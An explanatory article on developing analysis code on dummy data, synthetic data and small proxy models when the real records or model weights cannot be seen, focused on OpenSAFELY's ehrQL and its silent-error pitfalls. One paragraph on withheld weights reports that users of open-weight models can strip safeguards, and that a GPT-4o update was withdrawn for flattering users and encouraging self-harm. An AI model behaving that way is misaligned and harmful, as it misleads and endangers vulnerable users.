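# Dummy Data and Small Proxy Models for Writing Analysis Code Blind

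## Writing code for data or models the analyst cannot see

Many of the records that researchers most want to analyse, such as patient files and tax returns, are held by organisations that will not release them. Researchers can instead write the analysis code without seeing the records and send it to the custodian, the organisation that holds them. The custodian runs the code and sends back the results.

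Few people can write working code without something to run it on, so the researcher usually develops it on a stand-in, such as a table of invented patients with the same columns as the real table. Health and statistical agencies have worked this way for years. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models now do something similar. Before running an experiment on a large model hosted on someone else's machines, they try it on a small model or on a copy of the large one that has its structure but not its weights.

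### Why custodians withhold records and models

Deleting the names from medical records does little to hide the patients. Goldacre and Morley (2022), in *Better, Broader, Safer*, a review for the UK health secretary, explain that the rough date of a medical procedure, together with the patient's approximate age and location, is often enough to identify one person. For a woman, the approximate times at which she had children can be enough, which a colleague or another parent at her children's school will know. Anyone who finds the record this way can then read everything else in it. Covering more of the population in more detail makes a dataset more useful for research but also increases this risk.

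*OpenSAFELY* (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024) cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act as barriers to sharing data from health records. Patients have also objected, and about three million people had opted out of sharing after two English plans, in 2013 and 2021, to collect family doctors' records and pass them on to outside users. Goldacre and Morley expected the gaps to make the data less useful.

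Tax records carry a similar risk, because an exact income may belong to only one person. Raab, McCall and Cavin (2025) note in *Four checks for low-fidelity synthetic data* that someone who already knows a person's income can find it in the column and conclude that the person is in the data. Reiter (2009) points out in *Multiple Imputation for Disclosure Limitation* that statistical agencies have an ethical and often a legal duty to prevent such discoveries.

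Some AI companies withhold their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They do this partly for commercial reasons, because anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model without paying for the company's own interface (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). They also do it for safety. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of a downloaded model can switch off its filters and train away its safeguards, and how nobody can recall the copies. The paper compares two OpenAI models. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it had published the weights.

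The kind of secret affects what a custodian can safely release. A single leaked patient record can do serious harm, but a company guards its model's weights as a set because a single leaked weight is worthless.

### Download, remote desktop and code-to-data

The cheapest way for a custodian to give researchers access to data is to let them download a copy and keep it on their own computers under a contract. Shen and Vilhuber, in *Physically Protecting Sensitive Data*, credit this arrangement with flexibility and quick results. But the custodian can see little of what happens to the data afterwards, and each additional copy is another place the records can leak from.

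With a remote desktop, the data stay on the custodian's server and the researcher works there through a window on an ordinary computer. The researcher cannot take the records away but can usually look at them. If a patient's age reads 212, the researcher can scroll to the row, correct the code and try again. Some risk remains because users can share passwords or leave the screen where other people can see it.

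The third arrangement is code-to-data, which Shen and Vilhuber call remote execution. The researcher sends code to the data's custodian, who can read it before running it and returns only checked results. This output checking is a review to make sure that the results reveal nothing about an individual. It is harder than it sounds because tables that look safe separately can reveal something when combined. Suppose one request counts the people in a village who take a certain drug, and another counts those under 80 who do. If the village has only one resident aged 80 or over and the counts are 6 and 5, subtraction shows that this resident takes the drug.

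Under code-to-data, the custodian may also limit how many jobs a researcher can submit or how long each can run, which discourages exploration. Shen and Vilhuber add that researchers who commit to an analysis plan in advance may not mind. But even they have to write code that works on a table they have never opened, and a stand-in for that table helps them do it. OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing the family doctors' records of nearly everyone in England, generates one for its users.

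### Dummy data and synthetic data

Two kinds of stand-in for data are common. The invented table below shows the difference, with columns for age, diagnosis, and whether the patient has a prescription for a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The records on the left are the confidential data, which the analyst is not allowed to see.

| Row | Confidential data | Dummy data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
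| 1 | 34, asthma, no | 95, asthma, yes | 37, asthma, no |
| 2 | 41, asthma, no | 23, heart disease, no | 44, asthma, no |
| 3 | 52, heart disease, yes | 61, asthma, no | 50, heart disease, yes |
| 4 | 59, asthma, yes | 84, heart disease, yes | 57, asthma, yes |
| 5 | 66, heart disease, yes | 38, asthma, no | 63, heart disease, yes |
| 6 | 70, heart disease, no | 19, heart disease, yes | 68, heart disease, no |
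| 7 | 73, heart disease, yes | 47, heart disease, no | 74, heart disease, yes |
| 8 | 78, heart disease, (blank) | 72, asthma, yes | 76, heart disease, yes |

Dummy data are made-up records that have the right columns and types but are not meant to resemble the real records statistically. Making them requires only the schema, which is the published description of the tables, their columns, and the values each column may hold. In this example, the schema allows any adult age, two diagnoses, and "yes" or "no" for the statin. A program drew each column separately from those values, so one record describes a 19-year-old with heart disease who is on a statin.

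An analyst can use this table to check whether the code finds the columns, handles a diagnosis stored as text and produces output of the right shape. The table cannot show whether heart patients are more likely than asthma patients to take statins, because the half of each group who take them in the dummy data do so only by chance.

Drawing each column separately can also produce impossible records. Raab and colleagues note that if a table has dates of diagnosis and death, some invented patients will be diagnosed after they die. They suggest drawing the date of diagnosis and then a length of survival rather than a date of death. A custodian can also draw each column from the values that occur in the real data. Counts for any single column will then roughly match the real ones, but tables that cross two columns still will not.

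Synthetic data come from a statistical model fitted to the real records, and their makers mean to keep some of the relationships. A common method builds the table one column at a time. In the example, the program first draws an age from a distribution fitted to the eight real ages. It then draws a diagnosis from a model in which heart disease becomes likelier with age, and finally a statin prescription from a model that takes account of both age and diagnosis. Written as probabilities, with the bar meaning "given", the two recipes are:

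- dummy: p(age) × p(diagnosis) × p(statin)
- synthetic: p(age) × p(diagnosis | age) × p(statin | age, diagnosis)

In principle, the synthetic recipe loses nothing, because any joint distribution can be broken up into conditional ones like this. In practice, somebody has to choose and fit the models. Suppose the model for statins used age but left out diagnosis. Two invented 60-year-olds, one with heart disease and one with asthma, would then have the same chance of a prescription, and the link between diagnosis and statins would weaken. In *30 Years of Synthetic Data*, Drechsler and Haensch (2024) give the general rule that leaving an important variable out of the model weakens its relationship with the synthetic column. An analyst can therefore get a provisional answer about statins and diagnosis from synthetic data only if the person who built the data included that relationship.

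Drechsler and Haensch credit the idea of fully synthetic data to the statistician Donald Rubin, who proposed it in 1993 while discussing another article. Rubin had already developed multiple imputation, a way of handling surveys in which some people leave questions blank. The statistician fills each gap several times with draws from a model, and the spread between the versions helps to show how uncertain the filled-in values are. Rubin suggested treating everybody the survey had never sampled as one large gap. The survey agency would fill in their answers and publish samples of these imputed people in place of the respondents. The synthetic data were meant for much more than testing code, since an analysis of them would ideally give about the same answer as an analysis of the originals.

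The more closely a stand-in resembles the real data, the greater the risk that it discloses confidential information. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) ranks stand-ins on a six-level scale. The lowest level keeps only the column names and types, which suits very basic code testing and carries no disclosure risk. At the next level, the combinations of values in each record must be plausible (an infant can't be employed, for example), and the makers add the missing values and errors that occur in the original. The highest level is a near-replica that could replace the real data, but ONS rates its disclosure risk as extremely high and expects that it would probably have to stay inside a secure facility, in which case analysts outside would still need a less realistic stand-in.

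Some agencies get round this by pairing moderately realistic synthetic data with validation. The analyst develops the code on the synthetic data, then the agency runs it on the confidential data and returns the checked results. The US Census Bureau did this for users of the Synthetic Data Server, a machine at Cornell University that Vilhuber helped set up and describes in *Using containers for analysis validation at scale* (2024).

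### Layers, weights and activations

A language model takes in text and computes a score for every word or word fragment that might come next. It first turns each fragment of the text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the ones it receives. A final step converts the last layer's output into scores.

Weights are the numbers in this arithmetic that training has fixed, so they are the same for every text. An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the model computes while processing a text, so it varies with the text. For example, a toy layer with two weights, 2 and −1, multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the products. Inputs of 3 and 1 give an activation of 5, and inputs of 1 and 3 give −1. Real layers have many more weights and include steps that are not simple sums.

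Interpretability researchers try to work out from these numbers how a model arrives at its output. In a typical experiment, the researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is" and saves the activation vector that one layer computes at the last word. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of France is" and replaces the vector at the same layer and word with the saved one. Changing activations during a run is called an intervention. Finally, the researcher compares the scores with those from an unmodified run. If "Rome" now scores higher than "Paris", the vector at that point carried information about the country. If nothing has changed, the information may be elsewhere, or later layers may recover it from other words.

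None of this is possible for someone who can only send text to a model and read the reply. The researcher needs either the weights and a machine big enough to run them, or a host willing to run the experiment. NNsight, a software library for such experiments, can send the researcher's code to a remote machine that holds the model. This is code-to-data with a model in place of the patient records. The target model is the large model on which the experiment is ultimately meant to run. A proxy model is a smaller or more open model that the researcher uses for development.

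### Three questions to ask of a stand-in

Whatever the stand-in, the same three questions decide how much it is worth:

- Does code that runs on it also run on the real thing?
- Does the code compute what the analyst meant?
- Does the result on the stand-in predict the real result?

Code can run without an error and still give the wrong answer, even on a table of eight rows. Suppose the analyst wants to know, for each diagnosis, what share of the patients whose prescriptions are on record take a statin. The code counts the rows marked "yes" and divides by the number of rows with that diagnosis, including any with no prescriptions on record. On the dummy data it gives 50 per cent for heart disease and 50 per cent for asthma. The custodian then runs it on the confidential data, and it gives 60 per cent and 33 per cent without an error.

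The code runs, but the 60 is wrong. One of the five heart patients has a blank in the statin column, and the code counted it as a "no" because the schema did not mention blanks and the code did not handle them. It calculated three out of five, or 60 per cent, but the analyst wanted three out of the four known cases, or 75 per cent. The dummy data had no blanks, so they could not expose the mistake. OpenSAFELY's *What is dummy data?* cautions that dummy data are often cleaner than the real records in this way. The dummy result also gave no hint of the gap between the two diagnoses.

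On the synthetic data, the same code gives 80 and 33 per cent, which is a good prediction of the 75 and 33 per cent the analyst wanted. But whoever built the synthetic table did not model blanks, so it has none either, and running the code on it does not reveal the same mistake. A stand-in can reproduce the main relationship in the data and still lack the detail that the code handles wrongly.

Some of these failures are more serious than others. A poor prediction from dummy data does no harm unless someone mistakes it for a finding, since the custodian will return the real answer. Code that stops with an error wastes time, but the analyst learns that something is wrong. The wrong 60 per cent is worse because it looks plausible and the analyst cannot open the table to check it.

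An empty copy of the target model has vectors of the right length in the right places but no numbers in them, so it can show whether code is likely to run and very little else. A small proxy model computes real activations, so the researcher can also see an intervention change the output. The makers of synthetic data fit them to the real records, but a proxy model is usually trained separately from the target, so the researcher has to test whether the two models are similar.

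Code developed on a small proxy model can also run on the larger model and compute the wrong thing. OpenAI's GPT-2 small has 12 layers, while Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B has 126. If a researcher wants activations from the middle of the model and writes "layer 6" while developing on GPT-2, the code will run on Llama without an error but return activations from about a twentieth of the way up.

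## OpenSAFELY: how analyses are built on generated patient records

OpenSAFELY is open-source software for analysing English patients' records without seeing them. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, a research group at the University of Oxford, developed it in response to the COVID-19 pandemic, working with TPP and EMIS, the main suppliers of record systems to English family doctors. The software runs inside the suppliers' own data centres, which together hold records for over 99 per cent of the population. The records include diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and appointments, but not the notes doctors type in their own words. OpenSAFELY can link them to hospital visits and death certificates. Nab and colleagues add that TPP rebuilds its database every week, because patients change practice and doctors correct old entries, so the same query can return a slightly different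 group of people a week later.

At first, researchers could use the platform only for questions about COVID-19, apart from a few pilot projects. In February 2026 NHS England, which controls the data and approves projects, began taking applications for other research, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026). Project teams pay £25,000 a year plus tax. The wider service is a pilot that will end on 31 March 2027 unless the Secretary of State extends it, according to NHS England's *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform*. Family doctors' practices must also agree to the wider service. Over 80 per cent had done so by January, according to board minutes from OpenSAFELY (2026), so a study of diabetes, for example, may cover fewer people than a study of COVID-19.

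### Writing the query

A study begins with a repository, a folder on the code-sharing site GitHub that holds the study's code and a history of every change to it. The researcher copies a template and then uses ehrQL (electronic health records query language) to write a dataset definition, which sets out the patients the study needs and the facts it needs about each.

A dataset made with ehrQL can have only one row per patient, which surprises many newcomers because medical records are mostly lists of events. The Bennett Institute's *How (and why) we work with patient-level data in OpenSAFELY* (2026) illustrates the rule with two patients who take atorvastatin, a statin. Patient A has three prescriptions in 2025 and patient B has two. The researcher cannot extract all five, but can ask for the dates of each patient's first and last prescriptions and the number of prescriptions. Patient A's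 row then contains 12 January, 22 August and 3.

The institute's main reason for the rule is privacy, since researchers must decide what they need and extract nothing else. But the rule also moves much of the analysis into the query. If a researcher wants each patient's latest prescription but asks for the first by mistake, the dataset will contain a column of plausible dates without the other prescriptions that might have exposed the error.

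OpenSAFELY's manual page *Running ehrQL* works through a short query about asthma medication. The query selects everyone born before 2000 and finds each person's latest prescription for either of two asthma products, which the database identifies by 17-digit codes.

| Part of the query | What it does |
|---|---|
| `patients.date_of_birth.is_on_or_before("1999-12-31")` | Limits the population to people born before 2000 |
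| `medications.where(medications.dmd_code.is_in(asthma_codes))` | Keeps only prescriptions for the two products |
| `.sort_by(medications.date)` | Puts each patient's prescriptions in date order |
| `.last_for_patient()` | Keeps the latest |
| `latest_asthma_med.date`, `latest_asthma_med.dmd_code` | Fill the dataset's two columns, date and product |

The query returns eight rows when run on the manual's invented tables. Patient 0 last had a prescription on 11 January 2014, for the product whose code ends in 102. Patients 1, 4 and 5 also have a date and a code. Patients 6 to 9 have blanks in both columns because they are old enough to be in the population but have never had either product. Patients 2 and 3 do not appear, presumably because they were born too late.

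The researcher already has to decide how a script that calculates the average time since the last prescription should handle those four blanks. It is better to discover this now than after the code has gone to the data centre.

### How ehrQL makes matching patients

If the researcher leaves out the invented tables, ehrQL makes up patients of its own. The command on the researcher's computer is:

`opensafely exec ehrql:v1 generate-dataset dataset_definition.py`

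A laptop has no patient database, so `generate-dataset` produces dummy rows there. Inside the secure environment, the same command runs the query on the real tables. The researcher uses the same query in both places, so they can't introduce a mistake by rewriting it.

For this to work, ehrQL's table definitions have to be right. TPP and EMIS arrange their databases differently, and ehrQL lets one query run on both. According to the Bennett Institute's *How we test ehrQL* (2023), the developers run automatic tests whenever they upload a change to the language, and some of these tests compare ehrQL's table definitions with those in the two databases.

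The generator creates patients to match the dataset definition. In OpenSAFELY's tutorial page *Generate a dummy dataset*, the query selects patients aged between 18 and 80 and returns their age, sex and the date of their first clinical event. The output shows ten patients, the youngest 23 and the oldest 74. If the researcher changes the query to select only women, all ten are women. The generator also applies some common-sense rules to dates, so that nobody has a clinical event before birth or after death. Later updates added more of these rules, such as one that makes an address end on or after the day it starts.

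The generator chooses patients at random but starts from a fixed seed, so the same definition always gives the same rows. If a researcher edits an analysis script and the results change, the cause must be the edit rather than a new draw of patients.

An earlier version of the generator was less efficient. OpenSAFELY's *Generating dummy output data* describes a run of the asthma query in which it made 5,000 patients and kept the 500 who matched. This is tolerable when one patient in ten matches, but a study that matches one in a thousand would have needed half a million generated patients to yield 500. The current version appears to look for suitable values from the start. It stops with an error if the population is defined as both under 18 and over 80, because no date of birth can satisfy that definition.

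The generator still takes time to find suitable values, which is probably why it produces only ten patients by default. Ten rows are enough to show that the columns exist and hold the right kind of value. The manual warns that asking for more patients will slow the generator down, and OpenSAFELY's *Limitations of native ehrQL dummy data* adds that with a complicated definition the generator may be slow anyway or produce fewer patients than the researcher asked for.

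Ten patients are too few for testing most analyses. The ten in the tutorial's printed output include three men, three intersex people and four whose sex is unknown, but no women, so a script that compares men with women would have one empty group. The researcher can get a thousand patients by adding `dataset.configure_dummy_data(population_size=1000)` to the definition, but the wait is longer.

### From analysis script to released result

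Once the researcher has a dummy dataset, they write the analysis in R, Stata or Python. In the manual's asthma example, the analysis is a very short Python script that counts the rows of the dataset and writes a sentence giving the number of patients. The number is eight when the script runs on data from the invented tables.

A file called `project.yaml` lists the study's steps, which OpenSAFELY calls actions, and records which actions need another's output. This study has two actions, one that extracts the dataset and one that then counts its rows. The file also labels each output by sensitivity. The dataset, which has a row for every patient, is "highly sensitive", and the sentence with the count is "moderately sensitive".

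The command `opensafely run run_all` then carries out every action in order on the researcher's own computer. This full run can fail even if each script works on its own. For example, if the researcher has renamed a column in the query but a script still looks for the old name, the run will stop at that script. GitHub can repeat this test each time the researcher uploads new code.

To run the script on real data, the researcher needs an approved project and submits the job through a website, OpenSAFELY Jobs. The platform runs the query on the patients' tables inside the data centre and passes the real dataset to the script. Nobody on the research team opens that dataset, but they can log in to the secure environment and use a tool called Airlock to view summary results, as well as log files for debugging.

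Results must pass output checking before they leave Airlock, and some are never released. If a researcher wants a table for a paper, at least two trained people check it by hand, as the Bennett Institute explains in its history of the platform. A count of everyone born before 2000 would cause them little concern, but they would closely examine a table in which one cell held two patients. They can ask for changes, and only the outputs they approve go to the job server for release.

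### Supplying dummy data by hand

Generated patients do not suit every study, so ehrQL also accepts dummy data that the researcher has prepared. This can be either a finished dataset, with the rows and columns the query would have produced, or a set of dummy tables that replace the database the query reads.

| Option | What the researcher provides | Does the query run? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
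| Generated dataset | Only the query | Yes, on patients built to match it | A quick check that everything runs |
| Supplied dataset | One file of finished rows | No | Analysis scripts that need particular patterns in the data |
| Supplied dummy tables | One file per database table | Yes | Checking whom the query selects and what it returns |

Researchers who supply a finished dataset do so mainly to control its contents. A statistical model of asthma prescriptions by age and sex may fail to fit on random rows, and the researcher may want the data to contain a relationship that the model should find. OpenSAFELY's *Building your own dummy data in R* lists advantages of making the dataset with a script, including full control over each variable's distribution and over how variables depend on one another. But the researcher has to know something about simulation and update the script whenever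 the dataset definition changes.

A quicker way is to let ehrQL generate a dataset, save it as a file and edit the rows. Medical codes need care if the file is edited in Excel, which stores long whole numbers imprecisely and turns their last digits into zeros. Nab and colleagues describe this problem in lists of clinical codes. The two asthma codes are long enough to be affected, and if they were saved with the altered digits, neither would match the query.

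When the researcher supplies a dataset, ehrQL checks that it has the expected columns, that each column holds the right type of value, and that any categories are among the permitted ones. OpenSAFELY's tutorial page *Provide a dummy dataset* replaces one patient's age with the word "twenty", and ehrQL stops and names the row and column. ehrQL does not run the query, though, because it has no tables to run it on. When the tutorial next changes the patient's age to 2, ehrQL accepts the file and prints that patient's row with the others, although the query is meant to select people between 18 and 80.

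The same page then introduces an error into the query, so that it selects patients who are under 18 and also over 80. When ehrQL has to generate the patients, it detects the contradiction and stops. With the supplied dataset, it prints the same ten rows as before. A researcher who develops a whole study with a supplied dataset may therefore write excellent analysis scripts without ever running the query on any data.

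Dummy tables avoid this. For the asthma study, the command `create-dummy-tables` produces a folder with two files, one of patients and one of medications. The researcher can edit them to include difficult cases. For example, a patient born in 2001 who takes an asthma medicine should be left out of the result, and a patient with prescriptions in 2018 and 2021 should appear once, with the later date.

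Tables made this way can reveal mistakes that generated patients cannot. Suppose the researcher types 1989 instead of 1999 in the population line. The generator uses the same mistaken line and makes ten patients all born before 1990, so the output looks correct. But if the researcher has put a patient born in 1995 into the dummy tables, that patient will be missing from the output, and the researcher still has to notice that.

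### Inspecting and testing the query

Two other features make such mistakes easier to notice. The first is `show()`, a function that works in the code editor VS Code and opens a window displaying a table, a column or an intermediate result. OpenSAFELY's *Working with data with ehrQL* introduces it with tables for 100 fictional patients. In the asthma query, a researcher could view the medications table before the filter, after the filter and after the sort to find the step that removes a prescription.

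The second feature is a set of checks called assurance tests, in which the researcher invents a few patients and writes down in advance what the query should return for each. OpenSAFELY's *How to test your dataset definition* applies them to a slightly longer asthma query. This one selects people over 18 on 31 March 2023 and asks for their age, whether they had received an asthma medicine by that date, and the date of the latest prescription. The page sets up three patients:

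- Patient 1, born in 1950, has prescriptions dated 1 January 2010, 1 January 2020 and 1 June 2023. The query should return an age of 73, a "yes" and the 2020 date.
- Patient 2, also born in 1950, has no prescriptions. The query should return 73, a "no" and a blank.
- Patient 3, born in 2010, should not be in the dataset.

Patient 1's record can reveal two mistakes in the query. If the researcher forgot to exclude prescriptions after 31 March 2023, the query would return the June date. If the query took the first prescription instead of the last, it would return the 2010 date. In either case, the command `assure` reports the column, the value the researcher expected and the value the query returned. With random dummy data, both mistakes would be hard to notice, because the dates would look plausible and nobody would have worked out the correct ones beforehand.

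ehrQL also checks that the test patients could exist in the database. A date of birth, for instance, must be the first day of a month and cannot be blank. The tests are optional, but a researcher can attach them to the action that extracts the dataset, so that they run every time.

The tests can find only the mistakes that the researcher has thought to test for. The asthma query uses the condition `age > 18`, which leaves out people who are exactly 18. The researcher may want that, or may have meant to include all adults. The three test patients are 73, 73 and 13, so all the tests pass either way. To add a fourth patient, aged 18, the researcher would have to decide whether the query should include 18-year-olds.

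### The older cohort-extractor

Before ehrQL, OpenSAFELY's users wrote queries for a tool called the cohort-extractor, and they had to tell it what the data would look like. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY Cohort Extractor* (2020) describes the tool as a way to generate random data based on what the researcher expects of the study. For each variable, the researcher could state how often a value would be present and how the values would be distributed.

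An early OpenSAFELY walkthrough counts the patients in each of the regional partnerships into which the NHS then divided England. The researcher expects 99 per cent of patients to have a recorded region, with those patients split 30, 20 and 50 per cent among three invented regions. With 10,000 dummy patients, this gives about 2,970 in the first region, 1,980 in the second and 4,950 in the third, while about 100 have no region. The script then draws a bar chart of these counts. The chart only reproduces the researcher's guesses, but it shows that the plotting code runs.

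The old method was useful because the researcher could ask for 1 per cent of the regions to be missing, which ensured that the script was tested on some missing values. But it shared a weakness with supplied datasets. The tool drew its values from the stated expectations and, according to the walkthrough, ignored the rule for choosing the population. A researcher could have written the wrong rule and seen no difference in the dummy rows.

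ehrQL reverses the arrangement. The researcher states no expectations, and the patients follow from the query, so a contradiction in the query comes to light. But the researcher also loses an easy way to say that a tenth of the values will be missing or that one region is much larger than the others. Anyone who needs such patterns now has to supply a dataset or a set of tables.

### The shared environment and the public log

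Code written with dummy data can fit the structure of the real tables and still fail in the data centre if it depends on a version of R or an add-on library that the centre lacks. Nab and colleagues cite a study of more than 2,000 sets of research files from a Harvard archive, in which 74 per cent of the R files failed when rerun. After the investigators repaired file paths and supplied missing libraries, 56 per cent still failed.

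OpenSAFELY reduces this problem with Docker, which packages a program with the software it depends on. The researcher's laptop and the data centre use the same packages, and OpenSAFELY keeps old versions so that old studies will still run. Using the same packages matters more when the researcher cannot see the other machine. If a job works on the laptop but fails in the data centre, software versions are an unlikely cause, so the researcher can concentrate on how the real records differ from the dummy ones, including in number.

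The website that accepts jobs also keeps a public log of them. One early entry, OpenSAFELY's *Job request* 12645, lists who requested the run and the exact version of the code. It shows that the job extracted a dataset from TPP's database and succeeded, taking 2 minutes and 14 seconds. It also includes the configuration file, where the developers commented that they did not have dummy data working yet.

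Such a log makes it harder, though not impossible, to try many analyses and report only the most striking one, because outsiders can see how often a team has run its code. Researchers may keep their code private while they work, but they agree to publish it with their results, and in any case within 12 months of first running it on real data.

Dummy data make this openness much easier. Code written while looking at patients' records might contain a name or a result in a comment, so a custodian would have to read all of it before release. Writing the code on invented patients avoids this risk. Nab and colleagues counted 59 completed papers from the platform by January 2024, and all 59 had shared their code, compared with less than 0.5 per cent in medical research generally. The comparison is somewhat unfair because OpenSAFELY requires its users to share code. Still, newcomers writing queries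 for tables they can't see can look up dozens of queries that have already run.

### Trying the method on school records

Much of this relies on tables that seldom change. The Bennett Institute's *What we learned when we took OpenSAFELY from GP data to schools* (May 2026) describes what happened when the institute took OpenSAFELY to a setting where the tables do change. The National Institute of Teaching had asked for help with its Teacher Education Data platform, which holds records from schools.

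The first difficulty was that everything in ehrQL belongs to a patient, while school records have both pupils and teachers. The developers removed the concept of a patient from the language and showed with dummy data that the new version could reproduce real education research. They call it a proof of concept. It is evidence that the language can express such studies, but not that the code would run correctly on real school records.

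The second was the schema, which any dummy data must follow. The schema for family doctors' records has hardly changed for years, but the one for schools was still changing as more schools joined and sent new types of data. The developers judged that building a full version of ehrQL on top of it was not yet worth the effort, so for the pilot they used SQL Runner, a simpler tool that lets users query the database more directly.

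They had good reason to wait, because dummy data can become misleading when the real database changes. Suppose a school database stores attendance as the percentage of days present, and later changes to the number of days absent. Both are whole numbers that can lie between 0 and 100. Until somebody updates the generator, it will keep producing percentages. A script written on those dummy rows will run on the real ones without an error and rank the pupils with the worst attendance as the best. After every such change, the developers would have to revise ehrQL's table definitions and researchers would have to revise their test patients.

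A column's contents can also vary while its name and type stay the same. The asthma query depends on two codes, each of which has the same meaning in every practice in England. Thousands of conditions and medicines can have several codes each, so OpenSAFELY's users share lists of them, called codelists. Schools have no equivalent, and their categories for special educational needs and extra help differ between schools and change over time. One school might record "reading support" where another records "literacy group". If the dummy data contained only the first label, the researcher would have no reason to look for the second, and the query would leave out every pupil at the other school who got the same help.

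The institute's remedy is to standardise and group the local categories before analysis. This would also help protect privacy, since an unusual label can identify a pupil, and it would give the makers of dummy data a fixed set of values to draw from. The family doctors' records had such a set from the start.

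## OpenSAFELY: errors that appear only on the real records

The first outside users of OpenSAFELY worked at NHSX, then the unit in charge of digital technology for the NHS in England. In October 2020, before the government had decided who would get a COVID-19 vaccine first, they set out to count the people in each likely priority group. According to OpenSAFELY's *Project #1*, they relied mostly on age and a list of health conditions, and did not consider healthcare workers.

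In NHSX's (2021) account of the project, an analyst had a copy of the code and some outputs from dummy data within a day of deciding to try OpenSAFELY. When the team ran its analysis on the real records in December, the first results contained "a variety of errors" that neither the team's own tests nor the automatic checks on GitHub had caught.

NHSX does not list the errors, but the dummy data of the time could have hidden many kinds. That data came from the cohort-extractor, ehrQL's predecessor. OpenSAFELY's *Dummy data and expectations* explains that the tool generated each variable independently, which was usually enough to test whether a study would run from start to finish. But a vaccine priority group depends on both age and illness. If dummy 30-year-olds are as likely as dummy 80-year-olds to have heart failure, the dummy counts will be very different from the real ones, so a programmer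 can't treat an odd count as a sign of a mistake.

The errors were also hard to trace. A wrong count could come from the query, the script, the list of codes or the records themselves. If a group came out too small, NHSX's analysts could not look through the rows for the missing patients, and they knew little about this kind of record. The person who wrote the account had been an NHS analyst for six years without access to family doctors' records, and found the way doctors code illnesses the hardest thing to learn.

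### The cohort reporter

OpenSAFELY's developers responded by building a "cohort reporter", which describes a dataset without showing any patient's row. The later published version, *cohort-report* (2022), produces a table and a chart for each variable, such as age, ethnicity or region. An analyst can use these to spot, for example, a mostly blank column or a category the script does not handle.

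To protect patients, the chart leaves out any group that has fewer than ten people or makes up more than 90 per cent of the total. This can also hide errors, because the chart omits impossible values that appear in fewer than ten people's records. The tool does not redact the table this way. The analyst can study it inside the secure environment, but an output checker must check it thoroughly before releasing it.

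The public job log shows some of this work. Job 421 was an attempt to run a reporting script in NHSX's project, probably a forerunner of the cohort reporter, and it failed after six seconds. Job 443 ran the whole study in 32 seconds, and OpenSAFELY marked it "Succeeded". That status means only that every step finished without an error, and the study's counts could still be wrong.

A national specification for reporting vaccine uptake replaced NHSX's analysis in January 2021. OpenSAFELY keeps the code online as a public record, with a warning not to use it for decisions. NHSX concluded that more realistic dummy data might remove the need to debug on real records.

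### How generated patients differ from real ones

The patients that ehrQL generates also differ from real ones in several ways. OpenSAFELY documents these differences in its manual, and the Bennett Institute's *Messy Data to Meaningful Insights* describes the corresponding features of the real records.

| Dummy data | Real records | Effect on the code |
|---|---|---|
| Some clinical codes are random numbers | Doctors chose the codes | Runs; a mistake in the list of codes gives a silent undercount |
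| Addresses start before they end | Some may end before they start | Usually runs; negative durations distort the average |
| Age has no bearing on statin use | Statins are commoner after 50 | Usually runs correctly; may stop if a group is empty |
| Ethnicity may have no blanks | Blank for one person in five | Usually runs; can silently put people in the wrong group |
| No deliberate typing errors | An occasional body mass index of 200 | Runs; the average is too high |

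The clinical codes come from SNOMED CT, an international dictionary of medical terms. If a query asks for the code of each patient's first clinical event, ehrQL fills the column with random numbers in the right format. A script that counts the patients with an asthma code will then find none. The analyst learns to expect zero, but a badly wrong list of asthma codes would also give zero. On the real records, a list that lacks half the codes gives a plausible count that is too low. The analyst can partly address this problem by putting genuine codes into dummy tables.

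Errors in dates can be just as easy to miss. Suppose a patient lived at one address for ten years and at another for six, and a clerk swapped the start and end dates of the second. Code that subtracts the start from the end gets 10 and −6, an average of two years instead of eight. A statistical routine that rejects negative durations would stop, which would help expose the error. OpenSAFELY removes some problematic values beforehand, such as 31 December 9999, which stands for a missing date in the raw records. It leaves most other cleaning to the analysts so that they can decide what suits their study.

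Missing correlations in the dummy data do less damage, because the real run does not depend on them, but the analyst loses a useful check. If the script swaps "yes" and "no" for statin use, statins will seem most common among the young when it runs on the real records, and most analysts would notice. If statin use does not vary with age in the dummy data, the swapped result looks as plausible there as the correct one.

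An impossible value distorts the average of a small group more than that of a large one. For example, a body mass index of 200 may be a typing error for 20.0. In a group of 50 patients whose average should be 27, two such errors raise the average to about 34, which moves it from overweight to obese. In a group of 5,000, the same two errors add less than 0.1.

### A silent error with figures

Blank ethnicities are far more common than impossible values, so they can distort even a very large study. Suppose an analyst compares vaccination among White patients with vaccination among patients of all other ethnicities. The script puts everyone whose ethnicity is "White" in one group and everyone whose ethnicity is not equal to "White" in the other. In pandas, a Python library for handling tables, a blank normally counts as not equal to "White", so patients with no recorded ethnicity end up in the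 second group.

These are invented figures for 10,000 patients:

| Group | Patients | Vaccinated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as White | 6,800 | 6,120 | 90% |
| Recorded as another ethnicity | 1,200 | 840 | 70% |
| Ethnicity blank | 2,000 | 1,740 | 87% |
| What the script calls "not White" | 3,200 | 2,580 | 81% |

The gap is 20 percentage points among patients whose ethnicity is recorded, but the script reports 9. It gives no error message, and both of its percentages are believable. The same line of code gives the correct result on dummy data in which every patient has a recorded ethnicity.

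Leaving out the blanks would fix the script but might not give the right answer for the whole population. The example assumes the 2,000 patients left out are a typical mix of ethnic groups with typical vaccination rates. The Bennett Institute warns that data are often not missing at random. If people who seldom see a doctor are less likely to have their ethnicity recorded and less likely to be vaccinated, uptake among the remaining 8,000 will be higher than in the whole population.

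### Debugging without rows

When code stops, the analyst can at least find out where. In job 9607, for example, OpenSAFELY recorded that two steps exited with an error and that a third did not start because it depended on one of them. The public page gives no further detail, but approved users can find it in the job's log file in Airlock.

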